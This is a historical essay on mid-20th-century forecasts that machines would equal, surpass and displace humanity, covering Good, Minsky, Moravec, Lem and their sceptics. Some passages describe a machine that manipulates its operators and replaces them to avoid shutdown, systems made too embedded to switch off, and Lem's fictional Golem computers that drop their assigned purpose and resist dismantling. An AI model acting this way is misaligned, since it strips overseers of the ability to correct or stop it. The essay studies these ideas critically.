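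Vinge called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, because it is hard to say what anyone gains by following it. The ordinary golden rule can benefit you, since the person you help may help you later. A rabbit can't help you in return, and a superior mind has no obligation to reward you for being kind to rabbits. You would gain only if superior minds generally treated their inferiors the way those inferiors had treated minds below them. A machine would have a selfish reason to do this only if it expected a still greater mind to judge it by the same standard. The most advanced machine would have no such reason if it knew that nothing greater would ever exist. The machine before it could foresee this and would lose its reason too, and so on down to people. The incentive therefore exists only if no machine can be sure that nothing greater will follow it.

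Vinge also wrote that if people managed to follow the rule, this might be evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe. Good's own Bayesian methods can make this precise. Suppose it is equally likely that 90% of powerful minds are kind to weaker ones or that only 10% are. Before looking at how people behave, the chance that a new superior mind will be kind is 50%. If people turn out to be kind to animals, it rises to 82%, and if they are unkind, it falls to 18%.

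The calculation treats people and the machine as two samples from the same population of minds, which may be badly wrong for a machine designed from scratch. This assumption is more reasonable if Good was right that people will probably build the machine in their own image. People's kindness to animals would also be weaker evidence if they were kind only because they hoped for the same treatment from a superior, since a machine that expected no superior would not share that motive.

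## AI researchers who predicted that machines would surpass and displace us

Good was mainly a statistician, and he wrote his paper on ultraintelligent machines for specialists. From the mid-1960s, AI researchers made similar predictions in popular magazines.

Their predictions contain three claims that are easy to confuse. Machines will equal us if they can do whatever a human mind can do, surpass us if they can do it much better, and displace us only if humanity also loses its leading place. Surpassing us does not automatically lead to displacing us, since a government could own machines far cleverer than its ministers and leave the ministers in charge. The journalist Gilbert Burck (1964) moved quickly from one to the other in *Will the computer outwit man?*, where he argued that if a computer ever bettered human brainpower, its judgements would be better too, and it would finally outwit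 us.

### Equal by 1985

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist who helped to found AI research, predicted in a 1957 talk that computers would handle a range of problems "coextensive" with the range that human minds face. In the same talk, as Open Philanthropy (2016) noted, he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics found beautiful. In the 1960s, according to American Heritage (2001), he promised that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

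Simon's confidence came partly from a method he had developed with his colleague Allen Newell. Earlier programs tried possible answers one after another. Newell and Simon's programs first looked for the category most likely to contain a solution, then accepted a good answer instead of searching for a perfect one. A professor wrote one program of this type using the criteria of a bank's investment manager, and it picked the same stock as the manager in 21 of 25 cases. The result showed that a computer could copy a narrow judgement after people had spelled it out, which is much less than doing any work a man can do.

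Simon forecast that machines would equal us. He worried that this would erode the work ethic too fast and that masses of people would suffer from "the diseases of leisure", but people are still in charge in the future he described.

### Minsky's threshold and his disputed date

Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, wrote in *Scientific American* in September 1966 that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not have both. The programs of 1966 could improve only much simpler programs, so in von Neumann's terms they were still below the critical size. Minsky predicted that once people had written programs with a real capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin. *Scientific American* reprinted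 the main passage in 2016 as *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*.

The second requirement, recognising an improvement, is hard to meet. A checkers program can play its new version against its old one and count the wins, but general intelligence has no comparable test. A program that judged itself by a poor test would get steadily better at passing the test without necessarily becoming more intelligent, which is another form of Wiener's problem of the wrong purpose.

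Minsky gave no date in this article. In a longer extract in *The Mind of the Machine*, he wrote that it was hard to say how close the threshold was. But he thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as we are "and then stop". So he claimed that machines would surpass us, but left open whether they would displace us. He wrote that the presence of superior beings would utterly change what people do and hope for, whether or not people kept some control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to".

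In 1967 Minsky said that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), about a wheeled robot with a camera at the Stanford Research Institute. The robot, Shakey, pushed a ramp up to a platform, then rolled up it and knocked off a block. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Minsky said it would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that.

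Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. The article is careless, since it calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and it greatly overpraises Shakey, which understood about 100 words of written English. Three to eight years is also hard to reconcile with the "generation" of 1967 and with Minsky's work at the time. He and his colleague Seymour Papert had just started a two-year project to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told the reporter that it took a page of instructions to explain that "Mary had a little lamb" doesn't mean she ate it.

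There is also some evidence on the other side. Darrach put the forecast to other researchers, many of whom called the timetable somewhat wishful and asked for 15 years instead. American Heritage also quotes Minsky as adding in 1967 that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". That would mean by 1977, which is within the range *Life* printed. The remark sounds like a joke, and perhaps Minsky said something equally bold to the reporter without meaning it as a schedule. The dispute mainly concerns the date, because Minsky had already published the idea of rapid self-improvement himself.

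Minsky also explained his worry in the *Life* article. When the reporter asked why people could not just unplug a computer that got out of control, he replied that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy is like cutting off the country's food supply. He added that the Russians were only about three years behind. He and Papert thought people had to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of such systems, and Minsky said he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon, which funded most of the research.

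In 1970, Good also described how a machine could avoid being switched off, in a passage that lukeprog quoted. His machine recommends its own operators, choosing older men who aren't worried about losing their jobs, and has them paid well. Then it replaces them with robots. Minsky's machine stays on because people depend on it, while Good's manages the people who could switch it off. Minsky's version requires a much less capable machine, since even a quite stupid computer would be hard to switch off if it ran the power grid.

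### A date from brain power and transistor prices

Hans Moravec, a young researcher at Stanford, derived his dates from a calculation, which Simon and Minsky had not done. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, argued that AI had disappointed people because its computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow. His own program for steering a vehicle around obstacles with a television camera took several minutes to process each picture, so he often had to wait hours to find out whether a change had helped. He revised the essay in 1978, and the science-fiction magazine *Analog* published it in 1979.

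He estimated how much computing a brain does, then extended the trend in the price of electronics to find the date when people could afford a machine that does as much.

For the first step he compared the brain in two ways with the older KA model of the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. The first comparison was based on vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what we see as a picture with a million points. He judged the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation, such as picking out edges. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, so the cortex would perform 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 simple operations on a whole picture every second. The PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one, which made it too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. He then divided this by ten because a computer might not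 have to apply every operation to every part of the picture, which left about 100,000.

The other comparison uses information theory. If a system can move to any of N equally likely states in a time t, its "compute power" is

CP = log₂ N / t

measured in bits per second. In about a microsecond, the PDP-10 could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions, with one of 2⁴ internal registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. This gives log₂(2²⁷) = 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits a second. After corrections, mainly because different sequences of instructions can lead to the same result, he put it at 8.5 million. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons that each either fire or don't fire, and can change once every thousandth of a second. This gives 40 trillion bits a second.

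Dividing the two figures gives 4.7 million, which he rounded to "about a million". His two methods also agree less closely than they seem to, because the first covers only vision and the second covers the whole nervous system.

A more basic difficulty is that the formula measures variety rather than useful work. The molecules in a jar of warm air pass through an enormous number of states every second without computing anything useful. Moravec said that a stationary rock does little computing because it is so predictable, but conceded that predictability depends on the observer. He therefore had to assume that the brain uses its neurons efficiently. He reasoned that unnecessary neurons would waste energy, so evolution would tend to remove them. Small nervous systems that biologists had mapped did look efficient.

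The second step is better supported. A transistor cost about $100 in 1951, $1 in 1960, 8 cents in 1965 and a twentieth of a cent in 1976. Adjusted for gains in speed and reliability, the price had fallen tenfold every five years. It fell faster once it was low enough for a mass market, as with transistor radios and pocket calculators, and could then drop a hundredfold in five years. He thought processor prices were about to fall this fast.

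To find where the lines met, he noted that $1,000 would already buy a small computer somewhat weaker than the PDP-10, and that a million of these should equal a brain. The table shows how many of these computers a million dollars would buy.

| Years from the late 1970s | With the expected price collapse | With the usual trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
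| 15 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

He used the first of these two forecasts, which puts human-equivalent hardware at about 1986 to 1988. He expected it to cost as little as a pocket calculator about fifteen years later. His own long-run trend puts the million-dollar machine in the early 1990s, so the forecast he used is five years earlier only because of the price collapse.

The method has the advantage that mistakes in the brain estimate have a limited effect on the predicted date. On the usual trend, an error of a factor of ten moves the date by five years. Good had written that each neuron has thousands of connections. If each connection, rather than each neuron, counts as a switch, the brain does at least a thousand times as much computing, and the date moves by about fifteen years. An error of that size is serious in a ten-year forecast, but not in a forecast about the next century.

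Moravec's date depended on software as well as hardware, and he simply assumed that software would keep pace, though he had reasons for optimism. Octopuses, birds and mammals had evolved intelligence separately, which suggests that it is not a freak accident. He also compared AI with flight. With a weak engine, an aircraft designer has to get everything right, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. In the same way, he argued, the machines would be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement," because faster computers would let researchers try crude programs, see which worked and use them to write better ones.

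The evolutionary evidence supports his forecast less than it appears to. An octopus that works out how to uncork a bowl to reach the lobster inside is impressive, but that ability is far short of designing computers. By his own account, only one species has built a technological culture, so the step that matters most for his forecast may be rare.

### The descendants of our culture

Moravec argued that machines would equal people, then surpass them, and so displace them. Machines that only equalled people would still be cheaper to produce and maintain, would work tirelessly, and could operate in space without air or shelter. They would also work as programmers and engineers on their own successors, so they wouldn't stay equal for long. However benevolent people made them, *Homo sapiens* would "simply be outclassed".

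Hans Moravec argued that competition would lead machines from surpassing people to displacing them. He expected people and machines to settle space together. Because machines could turn lunar material into more factories much faster than people could build habitats, communities with more machines per person would grow faster, and people would become "a parasitic drag". In the long run, the ratio of people to machines would approach zero.

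The ratio of people to machines can approach zero while both populations grow. Suppose there are 1,000 people for every machine, that the human population doubles every fifty years, and that the number of machines doubles every two. After about 42 years there would be 1,000 machines for every person, though there would also be almost 80% more people. The argument therefore supports displacement much better than extinction. People would become a minority without anyone attacking them, and their survival would depend on whether the machines left them enough room and materials.

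He welcomed this. He reasoned that people die anyway and hope to live on in their children and their culture, so they should be glad to see the culture become as capable as possible. He thought machines could carry the information in our minds and genes, and might one day recreate a human community. He called holding them back "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide", because sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or something else would arrive that only a more capable civilisation could handle. He repeated the argument in almost the same words in 1988, in a passage that lukeprog quoted.

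Like Moravec, Good tied survival to the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, but he wanted people to survive. Moravec's argument works only for someone who cares more about human culture than about the people who now carry it. The argument about asteroids shows only that a civilisation should become more capable, which it could do with people in charge.

He proposed a way for "the egomaniacs among us" to keep up. A surgeon, probably a machine, would examine a clump of about 100 neurons in a conscious patient's brain and write a program that behaved the same way. The patient would press a button to switch between the neurons and the program. If the patient noticed no difference, the surgeon would remove the neurons and go on to the next clump, until the whole mind was running on a computer. The mind could then think a thousand times as fast, copy itself and exchange memories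 with other minds. He expected people to replace so many of their skills with better ones that individuality would gradually wear away, leaving "an incredibly potent community mind" that might also absorb whales and squid.

He described the future in confident detail, up to the point where mind had filled the solar system and was spreading outwards. He called it presumptuous to say what would happen only once it met another expanding mind, and even then he suggested that the two might merge. The essay includes acceleration, machines that design machines and displacement, but not Vinge's idea of a limit on prediction.

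Others held milder or stranger versions of the same views. In her 1979 history *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck described modern AI as the latest and most successful instance of a long Western tradition of trying to make artificial minds. She interviewed several researchers, including Edward Fredkin of MIT, who expected machines with goals of their own and doubted that anyone could keep a vastly cleverer machine as a slave. But he thought such machines would have no more interest in dominating us than we have in taking nuts from squirrels. Machines with no wish to dominate us could still harm us, though, as people harm squirrels by cutting down trees.

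The astrophysicist Robert Jastrow, who had founded a NASA research institute, published his forecast in *Time* in 1978. Because the human brain had stopped growing long ago while computers kept improving, he expected computers to begin to match it in the 1990s. He thought they would work as our partners at first and then surpass us. In his book *The Enchanted Loom* (1981), he imagined people moving their minds into computers and saw silicon as the next form of life. Like Moravec, he found the prospect inspiring.

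Alfvén's satire *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) is a history written from the computers' point of view in the far future, after they have displaced people. In this history, humanity's purpose was to bring computers into existence. People hand over administration and government because computers do these jobs better than officials and politicians. Then the system breaks down, and most of the population dies because it no longer knows how to live without it. The survivors rebuild the computers, this time so that they can maintain themselves, and it becomes unclear what purpose people still serve. Displacement happens through steps that are each convenient at the time, so the satire is closer to Minsky's worry about dependence than to Good's runaway intelligence explosion.

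Also in 1966, the British writer Maxwell Cade gave a political reason for such a handover. In the passages that lukeprog quoted, he argued that a country would get poor advice from its superhuman machine if it gave the machine too little information, but would in effect surrender the government to it if it shared everything. Any major nation that did surrender would soon dominate the rest, which would have to follow or submit.

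The table compares what these people expected.

| Person | Equal us | Surpass us | Displace us | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | by 1985 | not claimed | not claimed | worried about idleness |
| Minsky | within a generation | yes | possible | warned the Pentagon |
| Moravec | about 1986 to 1988 | yes | yes | welcomed it |
| Fredkin | undated | yes | yes, peacefully | calm |
| Jastrow | 1990s | yes | yes | welcomed it |
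| Cade | undated | yes | yes, through rivalry between nations | feared dictatorship |

Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, told the *Life* reporter that he hoped people and machines would work together, but that if he had to choose, his loyalty was to intelligent life, "no matter in what medium it may arise".

### What the rest of the field expected

The *Life* article claimed that everyone its reporter asked agreed that such a machine would come. A survey by Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, gives a better idea of opinion. In 1972 he asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field when a computing system would show intelligence at the adult human level, and he published the results in *Nature* the following year. Very few expected it within ten years. Most answers were divided about equally between twenty years, fifty years and more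 than fifty.

The dates in the magazines were not typical. Even the researchers who told the reporter they needed 15 years were more optimistic than most of Michie's sample. The fear of losing control was more common. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Most respondents still expected machine intelligence to enrich human culture rather than weaken it.

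In 1973, Oscar Firschein and three colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. They asked specialists to date and assess particular products, such as industrial robots and systems for medical diagnosis, rather than intelligence in general. Predictions about products are easier to check later, because people can usually agree on whether a product exists. But they don't show whether the experts thought machines would surpass us, since a machine might do all the work these products were meant to do and still be unable to improve itself.

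### Three sceptics

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the existing approach would even produce machines that equal us. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that AI researchers assumed the mind works by applying rules to separate facts. He thought people mostly rely instead on their bodies and a lifetime of experience, which let them see at once what matters in a situation. A programmer who tried to write this background down would never finish, because every fact needs further facts to show when it applies. Papert's page of instructions about the lamb is a small example. Dreyfus compared claims of steady progress to a man climbing a tree and reporting that he is getting closer to the moon.

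Like Dreyfus, Moravec noticed that the hardest abilities to automate were the ones people use most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common sense. Dreyfus blamed the reliance on rules written by people, while Moravec blamed slow computers. Both seem to have been partly right, since today's neural networks learn from examples instead of following such rules, and they need enormous computing power to do it.

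In a report for Britain's Science Research Council, published in 1973, the British applied mathematician James Lighthill accepted that useful work was going on in automation and in computer models of the nervous system. He was much less impressed by the attempt to join the two by building general-purpose robots. Scientists had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he advised readers to compare such promises with what earlier ones had produced. He identified the combinatorial explosion as the main obstacle. If a program has ten options at every step, looking ahead six steps means examining a million possibilities, and each further step multiplies that number by ten.

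This objection is serious for any forecast based on hardware. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only three steps further ahead in the same time, and on Moravec's usual price trend that speedup would take fifteen years.

His essay contains a partial answer, which is to solve problems in stages. A device with 30 parts and two options for each part has 2³⁰ possible designs, or about a billion. If an engineer can divide the device into six units of five parts and design each separately, there are only 6 × 2⁵ = 192 designs to test, although fitting the units together takes some additional work. The result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design, and the method fails if every part affects every other. Still, evolution seems to have worked in much this way, by assembling cells into organs and organs into animals. Lighthill showed that speed alone would not be enough,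 but he did not show that researchers would never find good ways to divide the problem.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected on moral grounds. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed when people confided in it and when some psychiatrists hoped to use such programs for treatment. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give some tasks to computers, even if computers can do them. He thought a machine might become intelligent in some sense, but its intelligence would be alien because it would not have grown up as a child among people, with a body and human needs. He distinguished deciding, which takes only calculation, from choosing, which requires judgement and responsibility.

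Weizenbaum therefore rejected Burck's 1964 inference that greater brainpower would bring better judgement. In his view, a computer shouldn't pass a prison sentence even if it could calculate the consequences more accurately than any judge. This argument doesn't show that machines won't surpass us in ability. Nor does it rule out displacement, because rival nations might hand over their decisions for Cade's reasons even if they shouldn't. It still matters because the handover would be something people did and could refuse to do.

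### How the dates turned out

Every forecast made before 1980 that predicted human-level machines by 2000 or earlier was wrong. The range in *Life* ended in 1978, and Simon's date passed in 1985. His chess prediction came true thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. Deep Blue won mostly by searching very fast, so its victory was little evidence of progress toward general intelligence. Shakey gave its last public demonstration in 1973. American Heritage reports that by 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems "science has ever undertaken".

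The researchers in Michie's survey made better predictions because more of them were cautious. The group that said twenty years was clearly wrong. The fifty-year estimate fell in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT did not have the intelligence of an adult in every respect, but it could discuss Shakespeare and tell a joke, which would have covered two of the five items on Minsky's list.

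These failures, like Good's missed date, do not test Minsky's 1966 claim, which was undated and concerned what happens once a self-improving machine exists. Nothing that happened before 1983 confirmed the claim either.

Moravec's forecast is the most instructive because we can see how he revised it. Moravec (1977) repeated his argument about processing power in *Intelligent Machines*. In another essay he used a looser analogy with evolution, in which machines had advanced one stage every thirty years, from electronic switches in 1920 to computers in 1950 and half-intelligent machines in 1980, with truly smart ones due in 2010. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) compared the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates, although his original date for human equivalence had passed three years or more earlier. He now expected a thousandfold gain in computer power to make reptile-like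 machines possible within a decade.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have hardware to match the human brain in the 2020s. In the 1970s he had expected such hardware at pocket-calculator prices within about 25 years, and his new date was again about 25 years away.

The price of computing kept falling, though less abruptly than he had hoped. By his rough figures, a million PDP-10s would carry out about a trillion instructions a second. The first computer to do a trillion calculations a second was ASCI Red, which Intel built for the US government in 1996 for around $50 million. If the price fell tenfold every five years, the same power would have cost a million dollars in about 2005. So the hardware he had asked for became affordable less than twenty years late, but no machine of that period could think like a person.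 Either the brain does more computing than he assumed in the 1970s, or software had not advanced as quickly as hardware.

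## Stanisław Lem on intelligence that outgrows its makers

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), best known for the novel *Solaris*, was less interested in when machines would surpass people, which AI researchers mostly argued about, than in what people could do with the results. He wrote about this in *Summa Technologiae*, a long non-fiction work published in Polish in 1964, and again in *Golem XIV*, a fictional book of lectures by a computer.

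Lem came to the subject independently, drawing on cybernetics, especially the work of Norbert Wiener and the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. His book came out in 1964, before Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines, but the English translation follows a revised text. According to Wikipedia's article on *Summa Technologiae*, the first edition had a ninth chapter, which later editions dropped after the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski criticised it, and the translation doesn't include it. The translation also mentions a power cut in Manhattan "a few years ago", probably the blackout of November 1965, so Lem may have written some of its passages on thinking machines after 1964.

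### A science that runs out of people

Lem began by observing that the number of scientists was doubling every ten years, but the number of discoveries only every thirty. Over thirty years, there would be eight times as many scientists and twice as many discoveries, so the average scientist would make a quarter as many discoveries. Science could keep up its pace only by recruiting more scientists, and eventually there would be nobody left to recruit. Lem called this the "information barrier", or the "megabyte bomb".

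Lem was careless with the dates. He wrote that at the current rate everyone on earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. A number that doubles every ten years grows 32-fold in fifty, so one person in 32 would already have had to be a scientist in 1964. Starting from one in a thousand, it would take about a hundred years. In 2013 researchers made up about one in a thousand of the world's population. His general point still holds, because the number of scientists can't keep doubling every ten years in a population that grows more slowly, but a lack of money may well stop the growth before a lack of people does.

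The shortage matters because nobody knows in advance which research will prove useful. Lem compared science to a lottery with a million tickets, a thousand of them winners, in which someone who buys only half the tickets may win nothing. That is a bad example, since the chance that a random half contains no winner is less than one in 10^300. His worry makes more sense if the winning tickets are bunched together, so that a civilisation that gives up a whole field loses everything the field would have led to.

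Lem described three outcomes, as if civilisation were playing a game against nature:

- It loses if it has to abandon one field after another and becomes dangerously specialised.
- It draws if it shuts itself inside an artificial world of its own making and stops trying to keep up with the real one.
- It wins if it finds a way of gathering knowledge that doesn't depend on the number of scientists.

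The civilisation Lem described still wants progress but has too few scientists to sustain it, whereas Stent, writing five years later, thought progress would end because people stopped wanting it. Lem thought that adding artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because their number could not increase forever either. He therefore considered two more radical remedies.

### Ashby's amplifier and the black box

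Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, compared his proposal to the steam engine. People became mechanically powerful by tapping a source of power in nature that a person could control with very little effort, not by breeding stronger slaves. Ashby wanted to do the same for intelligence.

He thought that ideas were easy to generate and that the hard part was selecting the good ones. If a formula takes 20 binary symbols to write, a random source will produce it about once in a million tries, which is no obstacle if the source is fast enough. In Lem's account of Ashby's calculation, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the binomial theorem several hundred thousand times a second. They also spell out vastly more nonsense, so the amplifier has to be extremely good at discarding it.

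Lem objected that a scientist does more than select. Ashby's machine could pick the best of a huge number of options, but somebody would first have to realise that those options existed. Lem gave the example of the idea in physics that some processes happen in discrete steps. No list of options would have included such steps until a physicist thought of looking for them.

Lem also considered how people could build a machine more intelligent than themselves. He imagined an amplifier with an intelligence quotient of 10,000, a hundred times the average. The number means little, since IQ ranks people against each other and has no unit to multiply. He thought that a program written by people sets the limits of the machine's intelligence in advance. This claim is too strong, since Samuel's checkers program had beaten its author by then, but it explains why Lem looked for a method that didn't require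 the builder to understand the result.

His answer was the "black box", a device that people use without knowing how it works inside. A man who jumps over a ditch, for example, solves a hard problem in mechanics, though he could not write down the equations. One experimenter had put powdered iron into an aquarium of single-celled animals, which swallowed it with their food and then responded to a magnet. This gave him a system with an input and an output, made of parts he barely understood. Minsky thought a program would need some understanding of its own methods before it could improve itself much, but Lem thought neither the machine nor its builder needed that understanding.

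The blog post *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* credits Lem with anticipating deep learning, because he expected people to evolve intelligent machines rather than design them. The claim has considerable merit. Engineers often can't explain how the neural networks they train reach an answer, and Lem welcomed Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, because it worked only "more or less". But he looked for his black boxes in living cells and chemical solutions as much as in electronics, and he had no method for training a large network.

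### Breeding theories

Lem's own remedy was "information farming". A fertilised egg grows into an animal although nobody has written out the chemistry, which he estimated would take quadrillions of formulas. He asked whether a scientific theory could grow the same way.

Lem used a children's game to explain how evolution collects information. Children in grey capes of different shades run down a dark grey hallway while someone shoots peas at them through a window. Those who get hit are out, and the others pass their capes on to the next group. After a few rounds nearly all the capes are dark grey. Anyone who saw only the capes could work out the colour of the walls, though no child had measured it.

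The farm would use molecules instead of capes:

1. People choose something to study and collect the first data in the ordinary way.
2. Chemists encode the data in trillions of large molecules that grow and change.
3. Each molecule's changes are meant to keep in step with the changes in the thing under study, and the farm removes those that drift away.
4. The survivors combine and develop further, until they contain a general theory in chemical form.

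In nature, the organism best adapted to its environment survives, whereas on the farm, Lem wrote, "that which expresses the environment most adequately survives." The coupling to the outside world in step 3 is essential. A river that washes gravel through round holes separates out the round stones, but they carry no information about anything else. Ashby would filter pure noise, while Lem wanted to start with something that already had some order, like an egg, and let it develop.

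Nobody has built such a farm out of molecules. Programmers do breed equations in software, by randomly changing a set of candidates and keeping those that fit the data best. But a good fit can be an accident of the period the data cover. Economists could explain why von Foerster's population curve failed because they had a model of why it had worked. Without that model, people who had only bred the curve would not have known when to stop trusting it.

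### Using what nobody understands

One drawback of Lem's remedies is that they would leave the scientist worse off. He compared the technologist of the future to a gardener who picks apples and doesn't care how the tree made them, but the scientist does care.

Lem rejected some people's hope that humans would always be able to follow a machine's reasoning, as pupils can follow geometry they could never have invented. A theory of society might need more variables than anyone could keep in mind, and a version short enough to understand would leave out what made it work. He recalled the fairy tale of a king who wants to learn everything. His sage brings a library on a herd of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, then a few thick books, but each is still too much for the king.

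Lem asserted this more than he proved it. A litre of gas contains more than 10^22 molecules, but we can learn most of what we want to know about it from its pressure, volume and temperature. Lem knew that physics has such shortcuts. Nobody has yet found any for societies, and he doubted that they exist there, where sometimes a single person and sometimes a mass of people determines what happens.

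If people can't follow a machine's reasoning, they will also find it hard to stay in charge of it. Lem imagined machines that coordinate a continent's economy, and human supervisors who need machines of their own to check the results. If the two machines disagree, the supervisor can't tell which is right and might as well toss a coin. Lem thought a law against machines too complex to supervise would not last, because economic demand for them would continue.

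Lem probably underrated how well people can judge a machine without following its calculations. Supervisors could compare two economic machines by their results, just as anyone can check how often a weather forecaster is right without repeating the forecaster's calculations. This works only for effects that someone is measuring and that appear soon enough to act on.

One of Lem's examples shows how human oversight of a machine could fail. The machine must keep the standard of living high, and population growth threatens it. The machine has to announce its plans, and a human board can veto them. It notices that births fall where people take a certain medicine against tooth decay, and reports this. The board tests the medicine on animals, finds no effect on fertility, and lets the machine promote it. But the medicine causes a genetic mutation that lowers fertility when combined with a second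 mutation, which is caused by a baldness remedy that the test animals had not taken. In time both mutations become common, and population growth slows.

The machine in this story never lies or disobeys. It follows a correlation and has no data on genes. Good hoped for a machine docile enough to tell people how to control it, but even a perfectly docile machine can't warn them of a danger that its data doesn't cover.

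Lem did not expect machines to rebel, and he called that fear a new version of an old myth about the devil. He thought people would keep the right to decide but would learn, after several painful mistakes, that they did better when they took the machine's advice. Humanity would end up as a "well-behaved child". He considered government by machine possible but undesirable, and wanted people to use computers to study society instead.

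### A strategist that loses interest in war

*Golem XIV* is a story about a similar machine. The inaugural lecture and the fictional history of the project came out in 1973 in *Wielkość urojona* (*Imaginary Magnitude*), a collection of introductions to books that don't exist. The second long lecture, *Lecture XLIII*, followed in 1981, when *Golem XIV* appeared as a separate book.

In Lem's invented history, the Pentagon wants a computer that can plan strategy better than any general. Engineers can't design one, so after 2000 they let programs evolve at night on a national computer network. The network produces 65 generations in barely ten years. The builders then educate the machines much as they would a child. They build in loyalty at a deeper level, like an instinct, on the theory that people can change their opinions but not their basic urges. A professor warns that a sufficiently intelligent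 machine could question every principle it had been given, and get round those it could not openly oppose. The government ignores him.

Golem XII refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence, and the army dismantles it. Golem XIV announces that it has no interest in American military supremacy, and doesn't change its position when people threaten to dismantle it too. Another machine, Supermaster, tells a committee of Congress that the best guarantee of peace is universal disarmament. The most powerful machine, nicknamed Honest Annie, completes nine months of education and then stops answering anyone. The United States has spent $276 billion on "a set of luminal philosophers", "luminal" because the machines compute with light.

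Lem's story can be read as an argument that people can't build a machine that plans better than any human and also make sure that it keeps the purpose they built it for. On this reading, such a machine must be able to examine assumptions, including those behind its task, and people can get it only by letting it evolve beyond their understanding. An expert witness in the story says that "the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave", which is very close to Wiener's remark about Greek slaves.

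Lem's story shows that a more intelligent machine could question its purpose and abandon it, but not that it would. A person can examine the reasons for loving their children and go on loving them. The machines in the story all turn to philosophy because Lem chose to write them that way, and he also mentions one, Ethor Bis, that passes every test of loyalty to its values. The story also makes the loss of control look rather harmless, though a strategist that preferred conquest to philosophy would have been far worse.

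In the inaugural lecture, Golem tells its audience that evolution has not been progressing towards humanity. It says that organisms are a means of passing on the genetic code and that people are an accident. *Votum separatum*, a page on Lem's official website, Lem.pl, claims that Lem had the theory of the selfish gene a few years before Richard Dawkins. The lecture does predate Dawkins's 1976 book, but biologists such as W. D. Hamilton and George Williams had developed the theory in the 1960s. Golem advises people to take over their own evolution, even though they must "abandon the human being", as Lem.pl puts it.

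### Levels with gaps between them

*Lecture XLIII* is about Golem itself and minds greater than it. Golem describes intelligence as a series of levels, separated by what Lem called zones of silence. A mind can grow steadily within its own level by learning more or thinking faster, but to reach the next level it must rebuild itself on different principles, without being able to foresee what it will become. Minds that have crossed a zone can't explain what they found to those below. Such a zone separates humans from Golem, which is above them, and Honest Annie is higher still.

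Good's runaway, by contrast, assumes that the next step is always within reach. Engineers could improve a car for a century without arriving at an aeroplane, because the designs in between are neither good cars nor able to fly. If intelligence has similar gaps, progress could stop for a long time at each one, however fast it had been before.

The gaps also make it uncertain whether a mind that crosses one is still the same mind. A mind that only becomes faster can check each change against its old aims and memories, but a mind crossing a gap can't, because it doesn't understand the mind it is about to become. It might lose its aims or stop working altogether. Moravec expected people to lose their individuality gradually as they replaced one skill after another, whereas Lem's mind has to risk everything in a single crossing.

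Suppose, to use an invented figure, that half of all attempts to cross a gap succeed. A mind that tried to cross five gaps would have a 3% chance of getting through. If it cared about its own survival, or about any goal that the crossing might erase, it would have a strong reason to stay where it was. So a mind probably can't raise itself without limit and be sure of remaining the same mind. A rise without limit is still possible, because if a thousand such minds tried, about 31 would cross all five gaps. Whether they were still the same individuals would matter little to anyone below.

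Lem gave no evidence that the gaps exist. Evolution crossed the apparent gap between humans and other apes through a long series of ancestors, each able to survive. The Polish critic Jerzy Jarzębski, whose views Joanna Zylinska summarises in her introduction to the English *Summa Technologiae*, found logical weaknesses in Lem's belief that reason can go on developing without constraint. He thought Lem gave his worlds a physical gateway to something beyond them, and so moved questions about last things out of reach instead of answering them. This fits the end of *Golem XIV* well, where both Golem and Honest Annie are silent and Lem doesn't settle whether they have risen to another level or destroyed themselves in the attempt. Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* calls Golem's departure "inexplicable".

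### A speaker cleverer than the author

Lem had to write the lectures of Golem, a mind far more intelligent than his own. He dealt with this partly by having Golem simplify its ideas for a human audience, so the lectures did not have to be harder than humans could follow.

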